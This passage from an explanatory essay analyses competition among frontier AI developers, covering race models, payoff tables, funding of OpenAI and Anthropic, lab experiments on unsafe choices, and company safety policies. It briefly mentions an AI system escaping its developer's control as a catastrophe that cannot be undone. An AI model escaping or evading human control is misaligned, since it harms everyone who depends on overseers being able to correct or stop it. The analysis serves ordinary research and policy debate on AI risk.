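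In the model, racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If the developers all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%.

The 75% is an input to the model. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half of their compute on research, and set k at the value that would make them do so. The model therefore calculates only what a common rule would change if the scenario were right, and can't predict how fast developers will go or how dangerous that will be.

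The common rule is also hard to imagine in practice, because it would limit capability research to 0.06% of developers' compute. Developers still reach the end in under six years because Gan assumes their compute keeps doubling every six months. If a slower race brought in less money for data centres, compute would grow more slowly and the delay would be longer.

Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The threshold for accepting a month's delay fell from 8.25% to 1.7%, and a common rule reduced the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5% to 10%, though not for this specific scenario. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, the model can explain the race without a prize, because developers that ignored the harm to one another and just wanted their income sooner would still spend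 more than half of their compute on research.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

A race in this model combines a prize for speed with a hazard externality. To see how much each contributes, Gan removed them one at a time:

| What influences developers | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize and the hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
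| The hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

A common rule lowers the probability from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points. How much of that drop comes from removing the prize depends on the order of the changes. Removing the prize first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is about 91% of the drop. If developers first start counting all the hazard they create, the probability falls to 33%. Removing the prize then lowers it to 6%, which is about 39% of the drop. The average over the two orders is 65%.

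The order of removal matters because each force makes the other stronger. A developer that counts only a third of the harm from its speed will take three times as much risk for the same improvement in its odds of winning. Without the prize, it has much less to gain from taking the risk. Removing competition for the prize would therefore eliminate most of the danger, but it would be wrong to say that this competition causes 91% of it. In the scenario with a 25% probability of catastrophe, the prize accounts for 69% of the reduction if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second.

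The common rule in these comparisons is the best one for the developers, but it may not be best for everyone else. Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people who own no part of an AI company, and what customers would lose by waiting years for better models.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

A rival's launch can also be a reason to hold back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study failures that firms survive and can learn from. In their model, two firms each have a new AI product that may be unsafe, and each can launch now or test first and launch later. An unsafe product harms the public and costs its maker money, but the maker can withdraw it, and both firms then know it was unsafe. A firm that launches alone with a safe product keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

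Suppose a safe product with the whole market would earn 1 per period, an unsafe one would cost its maker 1, and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Launching now would lose 0.10 on average. If tests would catch every flaw, the two firms' combined profit would be highest if they waited.

But suppose there is also a 33% chance that both products are safe, in which case a firm that launched first would keep 90% of the later market instead of half. This advantage is worth 0.13, more than the 0.10 a firm loses by launching untested. Each firm therefore launches now, whatever the other does. They share the loss, and the public gets two products that nobody has finished testing. The advantage is worth more when the products are alike, because they are then more likely to both be safe and compete later.

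If the first firm would keep only 70% of the market, the advantage is worth about 0.065 and neither firm would launch alone. But a firm that expects the other to launch will launch too, because two firms that share the market each lose only 0.05 at first. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out, and it leaves both firms worse off than if both had waited.

The result changes if tests are poor and one firm's launch reveals whether the other's product is safe. Suppose the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The chance that they are unsafe is 60%, tests catch 70% of flaws, and the first firm keeps only 55% of the later market. Each firm then earns:

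| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Wait and test | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. A firm that waits while its rival launches learns whether its own product is safe without launching it. So both firms wait and earn about 0.05 each, although they would earn 0.10 each if they both launched. Competition makes them more cautious than they would be if they decided together.

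This is too much caution only from the firms' point of view. In the model, the better outcome is usually for both firms to wait when an unsafe product would greatly harm the public.

For frontier AI, the incentive to wait is a reason to expect more careful product launches, but it doesn't do much to slow the race that Gan describes. A developer that delays a launch can go on training stronger models in the meantime. The lesson from a failure may also come too late. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can withdraw it and rivals can check their own models for the same fault. But nobody can withdraw a system that has escaped its developer's control, and there may be no second period in which to use the lesson.

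### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People who defend rapid AI development often describe it this way, saying that they would like to slow down but that someone else would then build the technology first. Critics reply that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model if the technology is dangerous enough, because even if a rival stops, nobody should want to build something that will probably kill them.

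The dispute is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose two developers can each build a powerful AI or pause. Winning is worth 10, losing to the rival is worth −5, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to both. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI matters. One developer's expected payoff is then:

| Chance that the first AI causes a catastrophe | Choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
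|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −9.3 |
| 5% | Build | 5 | −2.1 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −22 |
| 20% | Build | −10 | −16 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better whether or not the rival pauses, so both build and get −2.1 instead of the 0 they would get if both paused. At 20%, a developer would rather pause if its rival pauses and build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. A mutual pause can last without punishment for breaking it, as long as each side is confident that the other is pausing. With these payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 10%, and the threshold would be lower if a catastrophe were worse.

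Tan (2026) reports in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Tan thinks the conclusion applies only before a race begins. Once it is under way, a developer has to assume that its rival will build, so only the last column of the table matters. In that column, building beats pausing by about 7 when the risk is 5% and by 6 when it is 20%. The harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect this difference, because the developer suffers it whether it builds or not. If a catastrophe were worth −900 instead of −90, building would still beat pausing by the same amounts.

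Tan concludes that greater danger does not deter the racing developers and only widens the "suicide region", the paper's term for the conditions in which a developer deploys its AI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

The two sides mostly disagree about what developers expect of one another. Tan's algebra is right if the rival is certain to go ahead, but it compares only leading with following and leaves out the possibility that both hold back. It also assumes that the leader's AI is equally dangerous whoever leads and whatever the follower does. Dropping out of the race would reduce the risk if the leader, no longer afraid of being overtaken, spent longer on safety research. The critics show that a mutual pause could be stable, but they don't show how developers already racing would reach one.

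Gan gives another reason to doubt that great danger makes cooperation easy. Developers in the table can only build or stop, but real ones can also go slightly faster. Even in the scenario with a 75% probability of catastrophe, a developer that started from the common rule's slow pace would gain by speeding up a little, because doing so would add little risk and improve its odds of winning the prize. Its rivals would have the same incentive. So an agreement to stop might hold, but an agreement to go slowly would put developers in a prisoner's dilemma.

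### What the models take for granted

The race models assume that a slower developer can be safer. In Gan's model this is true only because safety researchers keep learning during the delay. Without that learning, going slower would only mean more time with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Gan also assumes that researchers learn at the same rate throughout the takeoff period. If they can learn most of what they need only by studying the strongest models, an early delay would achieve less.

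Developers in this model can't choose how much compute to devote to safety, which takes a fixed 5%. If they could choose, they would take compute away from customers, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. Real developers need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, so they have to weigh safety research against sales as well as against capability research.

The models' results also depend heavily on the reward for arriving first. Halving Gan's k lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 29 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling k shortens the period to less than 15 months and raises the probability to 81%.

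Polborn (2025) shows in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that when a small lead is enough to win, developers can end up extremely reckless even if all of them value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth only a hundredth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and two developers have equal chances of winning. If one can make victory certain by accepting an extra 0.1% risk of catastrophe, its expected gain is half the prize, which is five times the expected harm from the added risk. Its rival then does the same, and their chances are equal again. After a hundred such steps, the probability of catastrophe is almost 10%, and neither is more likely to win than at the start.

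Choi and colleagues list several reasons why a developer's lead might last. A developer with more users gets more data for improving its models, its best model can help build the next one, and customers find it inconvenient to switch. They also cite research suggesting that the advantage from data is weak when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping.

So far, a lead in the AI market seems valuable but far from permanent. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic sold Claude, yet by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's, even allowing for their different ways of counting cloud sales. This is limited evidence about a takeoff period, when a model that could do most of its developer's research might give that developer a lead no rival could close.

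The models also assume that developers believe in the danger. A developer that thinks the risk is 5% when it is 75% will go too fast in a race, and would also set too fast a pace if it helped write a common rule. Convincing most developers may not be enough. In Polborn's model, the probability of a catastrophe depends only on the least restricted AI that anyone builds. If a careful developer is stricter than its most reckless rival, it becomes less likely to win and doesn't lower that probability. So every developer ends up as reckless as the one that cares most about winning.

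Believing that AI is dangerous can even make a developer go faster, if it also believes that its rivals are less careful. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. If a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion, winning the race is worth $100 billion to it, on top of any profit. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' speed in this way. The premium doubles if the feared catastrophe is twice as bad, so the developers most worried about AI could have the strongest reason to race. If two developers each think they are the safer one, both will speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong.

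## Whether funding another developer makes the race safer

Someone who accepts the "saviour" argument has a reason to fund whichever developer looks most careful. Whether this lowers the risk depends on what the money changes. It can bring a new competitor into the race or give an existing one more to spend. It can also give the investor a stake in the recipient's success, so that the investor gains less from beating the recipient.

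Unless the funding is decisive, the competitors and their budgets stay the same, and the investor has changed only who owns the shares.

### Adding a competitor

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

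Suppose an industry has $100 billion, and two firms each spend $20 billion on speed and $30 billion on safety. If five firms split the same money equally, each might spend $12 billion on speed and $8 billion on safety. Total spending on speed would rise from $40 billion to $60 billion, and the winner would have spent $8 billion on safety instead of $30 billion. Even if the five firms kept the original proportions, each would have only $12 billion for safety. These figures are invented, and they overstate the problem if firms share their safety research.

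The pool of resources is roughly fixed when a cloud provider gives a newcomer chips it would have used for its own models. It is less fixed when an investor brings in money from outside the industry, although in a chip shortage some of that money only raises the price of the same chips.

Gan assumes the opposite, that each additional developer brings its own compute. The formula in the previous section gives the reduction in cumulative hazard that a racing developer requires to accept a month's delay. The required reduction rises with the number of developers, because each developer counts a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

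| Developers | Required reduction per month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, adding a third developer raises the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Adding a fifth has no effect, because four developers already use all their compute for capability research except the 5% that the model reserves for safety.

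In the table, any number of developers moving at the same speed create the same total danger. That isolates the effect on their incentives, but a real newcomer also trains and runs dangerous models. Gan therefore tries another version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The required reduction is then 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A fourth developer makes the others hurry slightly less, because the same prize is a smaller part of what the industry is worth. Total risk still rises because there is one more source of danger. Interpolating between Gan's published values gives a probability of roughly 56% with two developers and 83% with four.

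Even a single developer might go too far. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good, with a risk of disaster that lasts until both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the more advanced firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, because a stronger rival never reduces the percentage by which a further advance raises a firm's profit, and may increase it. If the rival's technology always cuts the firm's profit by the same fraction, that percentage doesn't change. Development then ends where a monopolist would have stopped, so the second firm does no harm as long as each can see what the other is doing.

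Having fewer developers also has a drawback that these models leave out. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that merging projects would leave fewer competitors to race but concentrate power and give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. Someone who fears a monopoly more than a race could reasonably fund a second developer even if they accept every number in the table.

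### Giving an existing competitor more to spend

Most of the money in this industry goes to existing developers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether that money makes them safer depends on how the number of firms compares with a critical market size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when there are fewer firms than this, even allowing for a possible catastrophe, but when there are more, the expected value is negative and firms still race.

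Suppose success is worth 10 to a firm and a catastrophe costs it 90. Reaching AGI then has a positive expected value if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If three firms are careful enough to keep that chance at 8%, the expected value is 2. If six firms cut corners until it reaches 15%, the expected value is −5, and each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they would continue anyway because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, which is much the same reason Tan gave.

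In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size, because firms use some of the extra resources for safety, but more dangerous above it.

A plausible explanation is that each firm compares winning now with letting the race continue. When there are few firms, the race is likely to end in something valuable, and more money brings that result sooner, so a firm is more willing to risk losing its place while it works on safety. When there are many firms, the result is bad on average. More money brings that result sooner too, which gives each firm a stronger reason to try to win now.

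Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. For a funder worried about safety, that favours backing an existing developer over starting another. However, nobody knows whether the industry is above or below the critical size, and an investor usually funds one firm rather than all of them.

Funding a single firm changes the gap between competitors. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. By that reasoning, funding the leader makes the race safer, and funding a close follower makes it more dangerous. Funding a distant follower matters less until the money brings it close to the leader. This is hard to apply in practice because a developer can lead in coding and trail in something else, so even its investors may not know whether they are funding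 a leader or a follower.

### Tying the investor's fortune to a rival's

A developer that would share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies one such arrangement, in which developers promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. It builds on Armstrong and colleagues' idea of enmity and points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster that damages the wider economy. Owning shares in the rival should strengthen that preference.

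Gan doesn't consider shared ownership, so the estimates below are this reference's own, calculated from Gan's formula. Suppose the owners of three developers swap shares until each group holds 72% of its own company and 14% of each of the other two. If one developer speeds up and takes a dollar of expected prize money from its rivals, its owners gain 72 cents on their own company and lose 14 cents on the others, for a net gain of 58 cents.

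With N developers and a share a in each rival, the owners keep 1 − (N − 1)a − a, which is 1 − Na. The contest part of the formula shrinks by that factor, so a developer now accepts a month's delay if

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p(1 − Na)

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5% × 0.58, or about 5.1% a month instead of 8.3%. Swapping these stakes would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Removing one of the three developers would have only a slightly larger effect, because the requirement for two developers with no shared ownership is almost the same. If the companies held one another's shares directly, the requirement would be slightly higher, at about 5.5%, because part of each company's holdings would be an indirect claim on itself.

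Most actual stakes run in one direction, like Google's in Anthropic. If one of three developers (N = 3) holds 14% of one rival (a = 0.14), the contest part of its requirement is multiplied by (1 − a/(N − 1))/(1 + a), or about 0.82. Its requirement falls to about 6.9%. The rival's stays at 8.3%, because a passive shareholder doesn't change what the rival gains by winning.

| Who owns shares | Required reduction for the investor | Required reduction for the rival it owns | Probability of catastrophe |
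|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns part of a rival | 8.3% | 8.3% | 75% |
| One developer owns 14% of one rival | 6.9% | 8.3% | About 72% |
| Owners of all three swap 14% stakes | 5.1% | 5.1% | About 54% |

About two thirds of the investor's fall from 8.3% to 6.9% comes from having more to lose in a catastrophe, which would make its shares in the rival worthless too. The rest comes from its reluctance to take the prize from a company it partly owns. But most of the benefit disappears if the investor bought the shares with cash that a catastrophe would also have made worthless, because it had just as much to lose before the purchase.

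The investor's shares in a rival pay out when the rival finishes its AI, but all these figures are based on a simplified discounting in which the whole portfolio pays out when the investor finishes its own. Correcting this lowers 5.1% to about 4.9% and 6.9% to about 6.8%.

The calculation also assumes that the executives who set the pace of research care about the value of the shares, which is as doubtful here as it was for pricing.

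A one-way stake is therefore a weak safety measure. If Google's money was never decisive, the stake does no harm in this model and may lower the risk by two or three percentage points. If an investor's money created a third developer where there would have been two, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 53% to 75%, and the stake would lower it only to about 72%. The type of funding that is best for safety in this model was worst for customers in the earlier pricing example, in both cases because it softens competition without making the rival stronger.

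### Funding given for safety's sake

Fear of AI has led some funders to back frontier developers. In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another director would oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy.

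The foundation thought that the few leading AI research companies would decide whether safety researchers had a good place to work and whether others took them seriously. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the best examples. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the foundation expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A board seat would let the foundation respond to events it couldn't predict.

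Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties that make its judgement harder to accept without question. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties don't mean the reasoning was wrong, but an outsider might have been more sceptical about how much influence the board seat would bring.

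Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's endorsement was more valuable to OpenAI than its grant money, because it signaled to people worried about AI that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. The grant was small next to the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced, but by Hoffman's count it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A relatively small grant can still have a decisive effect on the race through the endorsement it carries.

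In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without Open Philanthropy's grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company sooner, or that its original donors would have given more.

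Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI already has $100 million, a $30 million grant raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%. If it already has $300 million, the chance rises only from 95% to 96%. So, depending on how much else OpenAI had to spend, the grant could have mattered even though OpenAI already existed.

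The reply in that discussion was that OpenAI could have drawn on its founders' pledges. But Musk gave so little of what he had pledged that Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly as large as his total contribution. Still, Microsoft's investment two years later suggests that OpenAI could attract other backers once it had results to show.

*What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, another forum discussion, contains the plainest version of the objection that such grants speed up the race. A critic argued that if the grant sped up the race by even 0.001%, it could have done more harm than good. A defender answered that this would be an excellent trade if the grant also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment (research into making AI systems do what people intend). A third participant thought the grant had sped up the race by far more than 0.001%. Whether the grant did more good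 than harm depends almost entirely on these two effects, and nobody had measured either.

The same defender thought the money mattered much less than the people who joined OpenAI because they cared about AI risk. He guessed that they had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, although he didn't think most of them had joined because of the grant. His estimate supports the critics' case more than the defence's. If careful researchers are also unusually good at making models more capable, a funder that sends them to a frontier developer speeds up its work even without paying for any chips.

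Karnofsky later accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about these risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also stressed that the grant had bought a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

### Anthropic's early backers

Several of OpenAI's safety-minded employees left to start a competitor. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its former vice president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic with at least nine colleagues and raised $124 million, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

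Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led that round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to Anthropic, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, and Tallinn invested again. The venture firm Spark Capital led the third round, which raised $450 million, and Google was among the other investors. In a statement Anthropic published, Amodei described these investors as supporting research and products that "put safety at the frontier".

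The $124 million is less than half a percent of what Google alone has since paid for Anthropic shares, but it probably mattered more to whether Anthropic became a frontier developer. In 2021 Anthropic had no product and said it would concentrate on research. Ordinary venture investors might still have backed eleven people from OpenAI, though perhaps later or with more pressure to sell something. Google invested its billions when many others also wanted to invest, so the early backers deserve more of the credit or blame for adding another frontier developer.

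A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* thinks founders and early investors in AGI companies have increased the risk to humanity, and objects to a plan that would give them a large share of the proceeds. The commenter also thinks Anthropic invited people from the AI safety community to invest partly for their implicit endorsement, as Hoffman had said of OpenAI and its grant.

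### Can a careful developer make the race safer?

Anthropic's supporters could reply that adding another developer to the race is worthwhile if that developer is safer than the others. Whether they are right depends on whether only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

Suppose two developers are equally likely to win the race, and each would build an AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A third developer joins with an equal chance of winning, and its AI would carry a 5% risk. If only the winner's AI matters and the others don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. The newcomer lowers the overall risk unless the extra competition raises the risk from each rival's AI to 27.5% or more.

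Now suppose that every developer finishes its AI and any of the three can cause the catastrophe. Without the newcomer, the overall risk is 36%. With it, the risk is 39%, because even a careful developer adds some danger. The newcomer can then make the world safer only by making its rivals safer. Each rival would have to cut its own risk from 20% to about 18% to bring the total back to 36%.

The race among frontier developers looks more like the second case, since several of them run powerful models at once. The strongest argument for a careful developer is therefore that it changes what others do. It can show that a precaution is affordable, publish research that rivals can use, hire people who would otherwise have worked somewhere less careful, and advise governments using knowledge that outsiders lack.

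Better safety research helps in Gan's model, even during a race. If it became 25% more productive and developers kept racing at the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers respond to safer technology by putting 61% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, which raises the probability to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the gain.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a harder problem for a careful developer that stays in the race. Much safety research consists of evaluating models to find out when they are too dangerous to develop or release, and these evaluations lose much of their value if competition makes it impossible to hold such models back. A developer can publish excellent tests and still undermine them if its own progress forces everyone to move on before acting on the results.

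Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. This is the closest formal support for the idea that a careful entrant can make the race safer. But unlike a public project, Anthropic needs to win customers to pay for its chips, so it can't fall far behind its rivals without losing the revenue that keeps it at the frontier.

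## Evidence that competition changes safety decisions

If a developer has to stay close to its rivals, competition should affect how much care it takes. That is hard to show, because nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone with fewer AI companies, and a company that cuts a safety test short has little reason to disclose it. Researchers have instead had people and language models play a simplified race. Companies have also publicly explained some of their safety decisions, although they choose which reasons to give.

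### People in a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company competing with one other player to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which advanced them 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps.

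Unsafe development also earned more in the short run, with 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival played safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival was unsafe too. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had taken risks could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by the pair's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser could not suffer a setback.

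Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected their taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% version later because their theory implied that a lower maximum would make a clearer difference.

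The rules of the game may explain why raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did so little. In a nine-round race, they imply these average earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe round against an always-safe rival | Always unsafe against an always-safe rival | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

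As the maximum risk rises, taking risks every round becomes a very bad strategy, but a single unsafe round stays almost as attractive. A half-step lead is enough to win the whole prize, and one unsafe round in nine carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. Polborn's model, in which developers accept a little more danger each time, follows the same logic. Participants didn't know whether their rival would stay safe, so the table shows the temptation they faced but doesn't predict their choices.

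After the two predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the participant's odds of choosing unsafe next by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Participants whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

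The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that a bigger lead went with slightly more risk-taking.

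Patterns found after the fact need a new experiment to confirm them, and they don't establish what caused what. If a reckless player provoked a cautious rival into taking risks and then carried on as before, the reckless player's later choices would look like a response to the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both problems.

The bigger limitation in applying the result to firms is that every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful. A version in which some people played alone, or for a smaller prize, could test that directly. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game leaves out the hazard externality, which causes much of the harm in Gan's model.

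Executives also have more time than the participants did, and they answer to boards, employees and regulators. The experiment still suggests the hypothesis that firms respond more to a rival's visible shortcuts than to estimates of the danger. Someone could test this by checking whether developers shorten their safety testing after a competitor does.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. The models varied less than people did and tended towards extreme policies. Two models that chose the unsafe option about equally often could respond quite differently to the risk level, the opponent's last move or being behind.

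The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models that remembered the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate the payoff of a choice. Giving the models the correct arithmetic or relabeling the two choices changed some of their later moves, even though the rules stayed the same. A model's unsafe choice may therefore come from confusion or wording rather than competitive pressure.

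Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. Even a steady rise would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs change with group size. If everyone plays safe, each player gains 1 point a round in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five, so playing safe earns players fewer points in the larger group even apart from the incentive to win.

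These findings are mostly a reason for researchers to be cautious about using language models as cheap substitutes for executives in simulated races. They provide little evidence about how a company would behave.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That promise applied whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced it with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

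Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic therefore gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. But it also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do. It did not claim that keeping the pledge had already made it lose its place in the race.

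The new policy contains some promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
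| A competitor has adopted a much better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In February, "highly capable" meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, so the promises to delay don't cover ordinary product launches.

Anthropic has not promised to delay at all if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Armstrong and colleagues expect the least caution in that situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

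Competition may be only part of the explanation. Anthropic also called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid" and described some of the security it would need against the best-funded attackers as a "moonshot" research project. A company with no rivals might also want to drop a promise that could stop its work until it solved a problem nobody knew how to solve. But it would have less reason to make its new promises depend on who was ahead.

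Internal discussions from before February could show whether executives were more worried about rivals or about the safeguards themselves. Failing that, the best test would be what Anthropic does the next time it has a clear lead. If it delays a highly capable model until it can show that the risk is contained, its explanation becomes much more believable.

Anthropic could also change the terms before that happens. It revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the argument about rivals almost word for word but rewrote the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would now consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automation was a likely reason. The new wording may well be an improvement, but because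 the threshold is voluntary, Anthropic could also change it when a rival is catching up.

### OpenAI's exception for dangerous rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI allowed for a similar decision in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

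This clause lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, but that isn't evidence that it has loosened any. The clause also has a rationale unrelated to winning, which is that blocking dangerous help in ChatGPT prevents less harm if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. That reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control, because a second system that its developer can't control adds to the danger from the first.

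OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so its use of the clause would leave unusually direct evidence. The safety explanation would remain credible if OpenAI relaxed only the safeguards that the rival's release had made pointless, but competition would be the more likely reason if it also shortened tests for unrelated dangers.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic was blunter about the trade-off between safety and speed in its prospectus than in its safety policy. It said its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't accept similar limits, according to the extract in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures.

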